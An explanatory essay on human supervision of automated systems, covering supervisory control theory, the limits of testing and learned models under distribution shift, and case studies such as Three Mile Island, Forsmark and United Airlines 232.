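# Reliability and creativity in human supervision of automated systems

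## What does it mean to supervise an automated system?

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process while a person, called the operator, sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, while the autopilot holds heading, altitude and speed. So do control-room staff in power stations and chemical plants and, more recently, people who oversee AI systems.

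Automated systems generally do their planned work without help. The Danish engineer Rasmussen observed in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) that they still depend on human staff to maintain the conditions they need and to cope with situations nobody foresaw. Operators therefore have to work reliably for hours at mostly predictable tasks, but also devise a workable response on the rare days when the predictions fail.

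### The five tasks of the supervisor

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) put a computer in the place of the staff. In their strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop: it reads sensors, compares the readings with a target and moves valves or motors accordingly, with only general authorization from the operator. In a looser sense, the computer may only condense data for display or translate a command into detailed movements. Operators see and act only through the computer, so they may not know which of these it is doing.

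Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose an operator in a chemical plant is responsible for a reactor vessel cooled by flowing water.

Before a production run, she plans what to leave to the computer, what temperature to aim for and under what conditions to shut the run down. She then instructs the computer by entering the start-up sequence and the set points, which are the target values for temperature and flow. For the next several hours she monitors the readings, occasionally adjusting a set point slightly while automatic control continues. Late in the shift, the flow of water drops. The computer opens the valve further, as its program requires, but the flow does not recover. She intervenes by interrupting automatic control, starting a standby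 pump by hand and preparing to stop the run. Afterwards she learns that a clogged strainer had starved the pump of water, so she adds a check on the pressure upstream of the pump to her plan for the next run.

These tasks happen on different timescales. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate at very short intervals, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and what the operator learns may not change a plan for a long time. The work as a whole is intermittent and involves more thinking than moving controls.

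The computer can also take over parts of an intervention. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, extreme abnormalities electronically triggered the main safeguards, such as inserting boron rods and injecting coolant at high pressure. The operators took the follow-up actions and handled less threatening failures entirely themselves. Specialists at the time believed that people were far better than any computer at finding the best course in nonroutine situations. One reason was that an automatic controller needs equations for the process and a numerical measure of good performance, and engineers could supply neither for these situations.

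### Reliability and creative problem solving

Reliability is the probability that a system or person performs a stated task correctly under stated conditions. A cooling controller with a reliability of 0.997 per run should fail in about three runs out of a thousand, provided those runs resemble the ones the engineers used to derive the figure.

An engineer can estimate such a number directly by counting failures over many similar cases. Even with many cases, the estimate is imprecise when failures are rare. Three failures in 1,000 independent runs give a failure rate of 0.3 percent, with a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points, more than half the estimate. Major failures of large installations are too rare to count, so analysts draw a fault tree, working backward from a major failure to the combinations of component failures that would cause it. If a function needs four components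 and each works 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the function works about 99.6 percent of the time. If either of two independent computers can do the job and each fails once in 100 runs, both fail once in 10,000.

The calculation includes only the events on the tree. In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel described how a construction worker with a backhoe cut the power supply of New York's radar approach control centre. The panel doubted that any analyst would have predicted the event, let alone given it a sound probability. It advised great caution with figures such as 0.997, and noted that human performance and software are especially hard to include in the calculation.

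Creative problem solving means finding a workable course of action that neither procedures nor training provided. An ingenious idea that fails does not count, and neither does following the manual correctly, even under pressure.

The ability to handle unprecedented events has no failure rate in the ordinary sense, because there are no similar cases to count. Nor can an investigator rerun an event with the same person, who now knows the answer. Investigators can examine single events afterward, asking whether the action worked and whether anything had prescribed it, or they can put many operators through the same surprise in a simulator. A simulator study yields a proportion, say 12 of 20 crews, but only for one surprise, so an engineer can infer little from it about how one crew would handle all the surprises a plant might produce. Reliability figures are therefore hard to compare with accounts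 of inventive rescues, and anyone who compares people with machines has to consider both.

### New to whom?

A routine situation is one the designers foresaw and built, trained or tested the system for. A novel situation is one they did not foresee, though whether a situation is new also depends on who is facing it.

A situation may be new to the machine but familiar to the person supervising it. A route planner with no data on a road accident will send a driver straight into the queue, but a driver who has sat in many such queues will turn off early. Ordinary experience is enough to correct the planner, as long as the driver notices that it has gone wrong.

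The reverse happens when a fault that the designers analysed years before is new to the operator. By the definition above, the situation is routine, even if it alarms the operator. The automatic safeguards and written procedures should be enough to handle the fault if the operator recognises it and chooses the right procedure.

The hardest situations are new to both designers and operators. Rasmussen quoted two operators from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. One of them, Frederick, told Congress that the instruments were designed for the accidents that designers had anticipated, and that in other accidents "the indications are insufficient" and may lead an operator to wrong inferences. Following the emergency procedure, he had taken a high water level to mean that the system held too much water, when the reactor was actually losing water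 through a stuck valve. His colleague Faust described the crew searching several procedures for the right one, when nobody had written a procedure for what was happening. An operator in that position needs to solve the problem creatively, but first has to realise that this is necessary.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen's account of how people act helps explain why that realisation is difficult. He worked at a Danish atomic-energy laboratory and, according to the Surfing Complexity blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), had helped design a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. He distinguished three kinds of behaviour.

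Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement that runs without conscious control, such as riding a bicycle or holding a needle steady on a dial. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule that links a condition to an action. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a manual, and the person can usually state it. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits. The person then has to formulate the goal explicitly, think of possible plans and test them, either by trying them out or by using a mental model, an internal picture of how the system works.

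The same instrument reading can serve as a signal, a sign or a symbol, as Rasmussen showed with a flowmeter. An operator who is holding a flow at its set point treats the needle as a signal, a quantity to track from moment to moment. The needle becomes a sign when it triggers a rule, such as recalibrating the meter if it shows a flow while the valve is shut. If recalibrating doesn't change the reading, the rule no longer helps, and the operator must treat the reading as a symbol, evidence about what is going on inside the pipes, and reason that there could be a leak.

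Invention belongs to knowledge-based behaviour because the other two kinds draw on patterns that worked before. Rasmussen stated explicitly that signs cannot be used to generate new rules or to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. A technical system can be described by its physical parts, such as pipes, pumps and materials, or by its purposes. In Rasmussen's account, an invention comes when someone reasoning up from the parts and down from the purpose suddenly makes a new connection between them. The chemical-plant operator knows a fire hose as equipment for fighting fires. If she connects the need to remove heat with the hose's ability to deliver water under pressure, she may have found a substitute for the failed pump.

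Such reasoning is slow and fragile. People can hold only a few elements of a problem in mind at once, so they tend to follow one chain of simple steps and seldom go back to develop an alternative. Well-practised rules can also interfere with it, as they did at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen thought this interference was very difficult to study by experiment or analysis. Designers can at least avoid adding to the mental load. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen proposed displays that support all three kinds of behaviour and do not make operators reason harder than the task demands.

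Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, used the three kinds of behaviour to suggest which tasks suit machines. She considered skill-based tasks the easiest to automate, provided that sensors are reliable and uncertainty is low. Many rule-based tasks come next, because once a computer has selected the right procedure, it follows it more consistently than any person. However, optimization programs are brittle because they account only for the variables their designers chose. Cummings gave people more of the work as uncertainty increased. She added a fourth kind of behaviour, expertise, which people acquire only by using their knowledge under widely different conditions. On her account, a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a fault is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many faults in the same time.

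### The Fitts list and its critics

Long before this, engineers had asked which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, answered with a comparison that became known as the Fitts list. The ten psychologists in the group, who were planning research for American air traffic control, credited machines with speed, power, consistency in repetitive work, fast computation and good short-term storage. They credited people with the ability to detect faint sights and sounds, recognise patterns, exercise judgement, reason inductively and improvise. They wrote that a machine will try only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, whereas a person may try many others. They also cautioned that the comparison might not hold for future machines, because they could not foresee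 what engineers would build. Machine learning, which derives general patterns from large amounts of data, has since given machines a form of the inductive reasoning that the list credited to people.

Used as a guide to design, the list leads directly to supervisory control, in which routine work is automated and a person handles the exceptions. Yet Fitts and colleagues advised against much of this arrangement. They judged people to be poor monitors, prone to boredom and inattention during long periods of inactivity. If a person had to stay alert, they wrote, monitoring was "one of the worst kinds of work situations". They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. They also wanted operators to have active roles, partly because activity helps to maintain proficiency.

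Critics have gone further and objected to the comparison itself, because moving a task from one column of the list to the other changes the person, while the list treats the abilities of person and machine as fixed. A pilot who hands the flying to an autopilot has the new task of watching it, and loses some of the practice and feel for the aircraft that came with flying by hand. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

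This objection is serious, and the 1951 report itself supports it. Fitts and his colleagues described judgement as the product of experiences similar but not identical to the present situation. If the machine now handles most of the situations that provide those experiences, the operator's advantage in judgement may shrink because the designer relied on it. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, centres on this difficulty. The list still has some value, since a designer must decide whether to automate a given function, and advice to treat person and machine as partners does not settle that. But the list cannot be used to predict how well the person will do the remaining tasks after ten years in the job.

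### Stages and degree of automation

Automation also varies in degree. A ten-level scale that Sheridan helped develop in the 1970s runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the operator. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator.

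That scale mainly describes decisions, but a machine can also help a person see or act. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The chemical plant's cooling system illustrates these stages.

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator reads each gauge | The computer collects the readings and highlights the important ones |
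| Analysing information | The operator judges where the temperature is heading | The computer forecasts when it will pass the limit |
| Deciding | The operator thinks up the options and chooses | The computer chooses |
| Acting | The operator opens the valve | The computer opens the valve |

The degree of automation is how much of the sequence the machine does, from gathering information through deciding to acting. Two plants may look equally automated, but an operator makes decisions every day if the computer only gathers and analyses information, and may go for months without making one if the computer also decides. The National Research Council panel recommended lower levels of automation for decisions with uncertain and risky consequences, such as an instruction to an aircraft that the pilot may be unable to follow. It accepted higher levels for predictable steps, such as passing an aircraft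 from one controller to the next.

The scheme describes designs, but researchers dispute whether it can predict what operators will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and called for research on the problems that designers of real plants face. A plant's place on the scale shows which tasks its operator still performs, but not how well she would perform the others if she suddenly had to take them back from the computer in a situation with no written procedure. This matters if the organisation keeps her to solve rare new problems, because she may no longer be able to.

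## Why are automated systems reliable in routine conditions and weak in new ones?

The cooling controller in the chemical plant follows a rule that engineers wrote before the plant opened. If the rule is to open the water valve two percentage points further for every degree above the target temperature, the controller does this the same way at noon and at three in the morning. An operator working the valve by hand would sometimes open it slightly too far and sometimes not far enough, and would probably do worse towards the end of a night shift.

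Statisticians divide error into bias, the amount by which a response is wrong on average, and variance, a measure of how much it scatters around its own average. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose an operator sets a valve with no bias, but her settings scatter with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Her mean squared error is 9. A controller that always opens the valve exactly one point too far has a mean squared error of 1, and engineers can measure that constant error during testing and remove it. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a computer can also make a fully specified decision faster than a person, while taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria.

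Engineers can fully specify a decision only for the conditions they have in mind. The valve rule works because opening the valve normally lets more water through. When the strainer clogs, the flow depends mainly on the water pressure upstream of the valve, which the rule doesn't include. The controller keeps opening the valve, although this no longer helps. The controller is intact and still applies the rule exactly, but the bias that was small during testing is now large, and it will recur on every run in every plant that uses the same program. Ten operators with the same clogged strainer might try several different things, and one of those might work.

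### The design envelope

A system's design envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers specified and tested it to work. It can include severe emergencies. At a pilots' safety forum covered in *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012), Mike Carriker, a chief pilot at Boeing, said that a 787's autopilot stays engaged if both engines fail. A small turbine that turns in the airflow powers it, and the engines try to restart automatically. Terry Lutz, a test pilot at Airbus, added that an A380 can fly normally on autopilot with all eight of its hydraulic pumps switched off. The designers had foreseen both situations, so they are routine for the automation.

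Lutz was more cautious about a "big red button" that would recover an aircraft from any loss of control. He thought current technology might not be able to handle the complexity, and that testing such a system in all the "fringe cases" would be very difficult.

Engineers can sometimes find a system's limits by increasing the stress on it gradually, for example by loading a beam until it bends, but this often doesn't work for software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained that a small change in a program's input can cause an abrupt change in its output. Programs fail on specific combinations of events that nobody would recognize as dangerous, rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A program may therefore handle the extreme values of every input and still fail on an ordinary-looking combination of inputs.

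### Programmed systems

People write the rules of a programmed system, so any gap in a rule is something they left out. A flight-planning computer that ignores the chance that a weather forecast is wrong has the same kind of gap as the valve rule. Once engineers discover such a gap, they can often close it. In the chemical plant, they could install a pressure sensor upstream of the valve and add a few lines of code, which would make a clogged strainer a routine situation.

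Finding the gaps is harder, and becomes more so as the program improves. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command and control system whose developers had corrected faults as they appeared during testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults appear less often, so each takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A correction may also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most of the models used to predict reliability ignored.

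### Learned systems and distribution shift

To build a learned system, engineers collect examples with the right answers instead of writing a rule by hand. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its average error on the examples is low. In the simplest case, the average error is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of examples.

Training that minimises average error gives rare cases little weight. If one kind of case makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, getting all of those cases wrong raises a model's average error by only 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to correct the mistake. It does nothing directly about cases that are missing from the examples. A model may also come to depend on something that merely accompanied the right answer. Suppose engineers train a model to recognise failing pumps from sound recordings, and most of the failing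 pumps were in one noisy hall. The model may learn to recognise the hall instead, and nobody will notice until someone uses it in another building.

A difference between the data used for training and the cases that a learned system meets in use is called distribution shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the example of a spam filter trained on the email of one group of users and then applied to a new user, who receives different mail. They proved an upper limit on how badly a model can do after such a shift:

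error in use ≤ error in the training domain + ½d + λ

The term d measures the divergence between the two domains. Any two rules that the model could have learned will disagree at some rate in the training domain and at some rate in use. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest sum of error rates across the two domains that any one of these rules can achieve.

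The proof compares the learned rule with this best joint rule. When the learned rule is wrong in use, either the joint rule is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree in use at most ½d more often than in the training domain, where their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these together gives the bound. If the learned rule has an error of 2 percent in the training domain, ½d is 10 percentage points and λ is 3 percent, its error in use is at most 15 percent.

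Engineers can estimate d without knowing the right answers in the new domain by training a second model to tell which domain a case came from. If it can do no better than guessing, the domains are similar for the purposes of this kind of model. Because the estimate comes from a limited sample, the full theorem adds a margin of error that grows with the model's flexibility. Flexibility here means the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the possible rules can label in every conceivable way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million cases from each domain, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 68 percentage points, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful in practice.

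The bound is a ceiling, so the actual error may be much lower. It also depends on λ, which engineers cannot calculate without correct answers from the new domain. If λ is large, no single rule does well in both domains, so engineers cannot expect training on the first to produce a good rule for the second. Estimating d requires a sample of cases from the new domain, which nobody can collect for unforeseen situations. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no classification of independently drawn cases, whereas a controller's actions affect what it will face next.

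Finally, the bound is on the average error. Suppose the cases in use are the same as those in training, except that 1 in 1,000 is novel. Rates of disagreement can then differ between the domains by at most 0.1 percentage points, so ½d is at most 0.1 points. The bound might therefore be low even if the model gets every novel case wrong.

### How rare cases can cause most failures

Suppose a machine handles a million cases, of which 1,000 are novel, and succeeds in 99.99 percent of the routine cases and 40 percent of the novel ones. It would fail in about 100 routine cases and 600 novel ones.

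| Situation | Cases | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 999,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| Novel | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.07% | about 700 |

The machine fails about 700 times in a million cases, and about 86 percent of those failures are in novel situations. If engineers make it ten times more reliable in routine cases, routine failures drop from about 100 to about 10, which reduces total failures by only about 13 percent, to about 610. Raising the success rate in novel cases from 40 to 50 percent would prevent slightly more failures, about 100.

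These proportions depend on the numbers chosen. With the same success rates, novel cases cause most of the failures only if they make up more than about 1 in 6,000 cases. Engineers can rarely know whether they do, because the share of unforeseen situations is hard to predict. But the example shows why years of improvement in routine work may have little effect on the total number of failures.

### What testing can prove

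A system that has never failed in testing may still fail later. If a machine fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a large n, this falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A machine with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all n trials, so 3/n is the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for p.

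Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 operations estimate the highest likely risk by dividing 3 by the number of operations. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations of one kind without cutting a bile duct can conclude only that the risk is probably no higher than about 1 percent.

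The limit applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the trials. The improved machine in the example above, which fails once in 100,000 routine cases, has about a three-in-four chance of passing 30,000 routine trials without a failure. If it passed, the engineers could claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 routine cases. Its failure rate in actual use would be about six times that limit because of the novel cases. If the engineers had drawn the 30,000 trials at random from actual use, about 30 would have been novel, and the machine would have failed about 18 of those.

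Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software. Test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in operation, and engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. They did not even know how to measure how demanding an environment was. Sampling from actual use avoids part of this problem, but only once the system is operating and only while conditions stay the same.

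For the most critical systems, the number of trials needed is also prohibitive. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini. By the 3/n rule, showing through testing alone that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine.

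Faster computers have since made testing cheaper. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers could now simulate far more tests, but the results then depend more heavily on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. If a simulator's builders never thought of a clogged strainer, it will not simulate one, however many tests they run. Littlewood and Strigini rejected any fixed numerical limit on the level of dependability engineers can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. A short program for shutting down a reactor, for example, is easier to assess than a national air traffic control system.

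According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Requisite variety

If engineers cannot test for every situation, they might at least give the machine more ways to respond. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out the minimum number of responses that a controller needs. Suppose nine disturbances can affect a plant, its controller has three responses, and no two disturbances lead to the same outcome if the controller responds to both in the same way. At most three disturbances can then lead to any one outcome, one for each response. The nine disturbances must therefore lead to at least three different outcomes, however well the controller chooses.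 To turn all nine into the desired outcome, it would need at least nine responses.

This is the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* expresses it as:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the number of possibilities measured on a logarithmic scale. E refers to the outcomes, D to the disturbances and R to the controller's responses. K is the variety the system absorbs without any response from the controller. For example, a large tank of water absorbs brief changes in heating because it warms slowly.

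The law explains why a machine with a fixed set of responses must fail if disturbances become varied enough. Building a better valve doesn't remove this limit, because the law follows from counting the combinations of disturbances and responses, whatever the machine is made of.

The law does not fully explain failures in new situations, though. People often quote it in a stronger form, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it ignores K, and gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. Having many responses is also not enough if none of them fixes the problem. The cooling controller can set its valve to any of a hundred positions, but none of them will clear the strainer.

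The law applies equally to people. The number of possible disturbances has no limit, so no operator knows enough responses to match them all. She has an advantage over an automated system only if she can devise a response that nobody planned in advance, such as cooling the vessel with a fire hose, and work out when to use it.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance drops rapidly or collapses when events push it beyond what it can handle. He calls the opposite property graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond the normal range by finding new resources, changing priorities or reorganising the work. His example is a hospital emergency department that changes how it works as patient numbers rise, up to a mass casualty event.

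A system may fail to stretch for different reasons. Woods calls the point at which current demands have used up its capacity to respond saturation. If disturbances keep arriving faster than the system can handle them, it decompensates, meaning its responses fall behind and its performance may suddenly collapse. Groups within an organisation may also work against one another, or people may keep using an old approach despite new evidence against it. Woods cites the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* as an example of discounted evidence. Managers were under pressure to meet production goals even though indicators showed that the system was operating well outside its boundaries.

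Woods argues that most systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. One reason is that staff anticipate problems and quietly make up for what the design lacks. Managers see smooth operation and may cut the spare time, staff or equipment that made it possible. At the forum that Rosenkrans reported, Woods described the same false impression in air transport, where everything "looks simple and runs super smooth until it doesn't". One audience member worried that plans for denser air traffic could put aircraft so close together that a pilot could not safely turn away from the programmed path, which would make the pilot's ability to improvise of little use.

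Woods's account covers the whole system, including its staff and spare resources, whereas Ashby's law covers only a controller's responses. The account is less useful for predicting which system will collapse, because its key evidence comes from case studies of organisations that coped or failed. An investigator who already knows the outcome can easily find extensibility in the successes and brittleness in the failures. To assess a system in advance, Woods proposes measuring its remaining capacity against the demands it is about to face. This works best for countable resources, such as hospital beds. It may give no warning when a machine has plenty of capacity left but is acting on a wrong model.

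### How a controller can hide a growing fault

In the chemical plant, an operator who knows where to look can easily see the remaining capacity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vessel needs 60 litres of cooling water a minute. With a clean strainer, the fully open valve can deliver 100. As the strainer clogs, this maximum falls by 5 litres a minute every hour, and the controller opens the valve further to keep the flow constant.

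| Hours since clogging began | Maximum flow (litres a minute) | Valve opening | Actual flow (litres a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 75% | 60 |
| 8 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

For eight hours the flow and the temperature look normal because the controller compensates for the fault by opening the valve further. The flow drops once the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An operator who watches only the flow will think the trouble has just begun. If she had controlled the valve by hand, she would have had to keep opening it and might well have wondered why.

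Bainbridge argued that automatic control camouflages failures by counteracting the changes that would reveal them, so the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. Because a controller is designed to counteract such changes, a better one hides the fault more completely. Bainbridge did not measure how often such faults occur or how many end in accidents.

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also watch for unusual movements in variables, such as the valve opening in this plant. An alarm at 75 percent would give the operator four hours before the controller ran out of capacity. The alarm works only if the designers choose the right variable to monitor, so it is more useful against foreseen kinds of fault than against completely new ones.

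She also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and warned designers against copying the human tendency to get worse gradually, because operators find this harder to detect. Her advice is compatible with Woods's wish for systems that stretch if the people in charge can see the stretching. Hospital staff who open an extra ward in an emergency know that they have used up some of the hospital's reserve, but the operator watching the flow meter has no such sign that the valve is nearly fully open.

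### Are people any better?

None of this shows that a person would do better in a novel situation. People also struggle with the unfamiliar, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Some human work is unreliable even in normal conditions. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, which was then only a proposal. They argued that because human surgeons were known to fail quite often, even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, partly by operating where a surgeon could not.

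The case for keeping an operator therefore depends on how she compares with the machine, which may vary with the situation. Her advantage is greatest when the situation is new only to the machine, and much less certain when it is new to her as well. Her advantage may also shrink as machines improve, so comparisons with older machines may not hold for the AI systems of 2026.

Average success rates alone also cannot show whether an operator is worth keeping. In the invented example, the machine succeeds in 400 of the 1,000 novel cases. Suppose an operator working alone would succeed in only 300. If she took over every novel case, failures would rise from 600 to 700. If she took over only the 600 cases in which the machine would fail, and succeeded in 30 percent of them, she would prevent 180 failures. But she would prevent none if all 300 of her successes were in cases the machine could handle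 anyway. An investigator therefore has to find out how well she handles the cases in which the machine fails, and whether she can recognise them in time.

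## How often do operators save situations that automation cannot handle?

Nobody keeps a complete record of the emergencies operators have resolved after automation failed. Researchers have detailed accounts of a few rescues, along with surveys and observations of ordinary work. To judge how inventive the operators were, a reader has to separate actions that a designer, procedure or instructor had provided from those the operators devised themselves.

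### Vandellòs and Forsmark

On the evening of 19 October 1989, Vandellòs 1, a Spanish nuclear reactor cooled by carbon dioxide gas, was running steadily when its instruments showed turbine vibrations off the scale. Moments later an explosion shook the control room. According to *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, the vibrations had broken lubricating oil pipes, starting a fire, and had damaged the generator, which leaked hydrogen that exploded.

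The reactor shut down automatically, but its core still produced heat, and the equipment for removing that heat was failing. The fire melted the compressed-air pipes that worked most of the valves and destroyed electrical cables. The lights around the turbines went out, and the internal communication system failed. Sea water from the turbine cooling system ran through a door that someone had left open and flooded the reactor building. The temperature rose to within 5 °C of the point at which the plant could have lost all cooling.

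The operators concentrated on keeping the two remaining main circulation fans running. Each air-driven valve had a hand wheel, and staff used these wheels to make the adjustments that the automatic system no longer could. By the next day they had restored heat removal.

Turning a valve by hand required no invention, since the designers had fitted the wheels for this purpose, but deciding which valves to turn, and in what order, may have required some because fire and flood had disabled so much equipment at once. Lackman and Söderlund, who summarised training material for simulator instructors, do not say which of the adjustments a procedure covered.

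At 13:20 on 25 July 2006, a short circuit in a 400-kilovolt switchyard outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden sent a surge into the electrical system of reactor 1. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but the surge had disabled several of the units that should have kept the power supply uninterrupted, so two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to start automatically. Sensor signals stopped reaching the control room. The operators could no longer see the positions of the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, so they could not be sure that the shutdown was working.

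After 22 minutes the operators connected the two generators by hand. The instruments came back, and the operators confirmed the rod positions and continued the automatic shutdown sequence. International guidelines call for automatic safety systems to handle foreseen events alone for about the first 30 minutes, so that operators have time to think before they act. The Forsmark operators had to step in sooner.

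The investigation concluded that the core would probably have melted if all four parts of the power system had failed and nobody had intervened for eight hours. But two of the four parts kept working, so the finding does not show that the operators prevented a meltdown. As at Vandellòs, the operators used a manual option that the plant already had. Working out what was wrong without their instruments was probably harder, but Lackman and Söderlund do not describe how the operators reasoned.

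### United Airlines 232

Investigators documented invention much more clearly in an accident three months before the Vandellòs fire. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet on a flight from Denver to Chicago. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The autopilot had been flying, but it relied on the same surfaces and could no longer control the plane.

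The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control too unlikely to need a procedure. In the closest exercise that pilots practised, one of the three hydraulic systems still worked. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the crew first tried the methods they knew. They went through the checklist for shutting down an engine and deployed a small airflow-driven generator to run a backup hydraulic pump, but this did not help because the hydraulic fluid was gone.

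Meanwhile, the aircraft had begun a descending right turn that neither pilot could stop with the controls. The captain reduced the left engine's thrust. The right engine was then pushing harder than the left, which swung the nose left and brought the wings level. Pilots know that uneven thrust turns an aircraft, but this crew had to control theirs using only thrust.

This was extremely difficult because the aircraft kept rising and falling in a cycle of about 60 seconds and kept turning right. The crew tried to counter the cycle by adding and cutting thrust, while setting the two engines unequally to counter the turn. An off-duty DC-10 instructor among the passengers offered to help, and the captain put him in charge of the throttles, which he worked with both hands. This freed the other pilots to keep trying the flight controls. Much of the rest of the descent followed established methods.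 The crew dumped fuel, lowered the landing gear by the alternate procedure and looked up the figures for landing without flaps.

Near the ground, the improvised method conflicted with normal landing technique. About 18 seconds before impact, the captain called for closed throttles. The instructor answered that they would lose the aircraft if he closed them, because the thrust was turning it. The right wing then dropped and hit the Sioux City runway first, and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived and 112 died, including one passenger who died a month later.

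Investigators later had DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator. The pilots could control speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but found it virtually impossible to control all four at once. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway and that training would not have helped. It wrote that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

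The simulator trials tested whether pilots could land the aircraft, so they do not show how many crews would have thought of steering it with the engines. Still, United 232 is stronger evidence of creative problem solving than Forsmark or Vandellòs, because the method was in neither the crew's procedures nor their training, and without it they had no way to stop the turn. Training did account for part of the success, since the investigators credited the pilots' teamwork to a crew cooperation course that United had run for a decade.

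### NASA's calculation

Three cases are too few to show how often operators save a situation. Researchers at NASA tried to estimate the frequency because they disagreed with how designers were using accident statistics. Human error plays a part in up to 80 percent of aviation accidents. In 2016 Uber cited pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and argued that the fastest way to safe air taxis was to make them fully autonomous as soon as possible. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, objected that such statistics leave out what people do on the flights that end safely.

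They combined the 80 percent with two other figures. Boeing had counted accidents among the world's commercial jets from 2007 to 2016, and an American study had found that pilots managed aircraft malfunctions on 20 percent of normal flights. Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, set out the result in a table:

| Outcome linked to human intervention? | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
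|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| No | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| All | 243,999,612 | 388 |

The 310 accidents that involved human error are 80 percent of the 388 accidents, and the 48.8 million interventions are 20 percent of the number of flights without an accident. That is about 157,000 interventions for every accident that involved human error.

The comparison is right about base rates. If people take part in every flight, they will also take part in most accidents, so the 80 percent figure cannot show that aircraft would be safer without them. Removing them would improve safety only if whatever replaced them caused fewer accidents.

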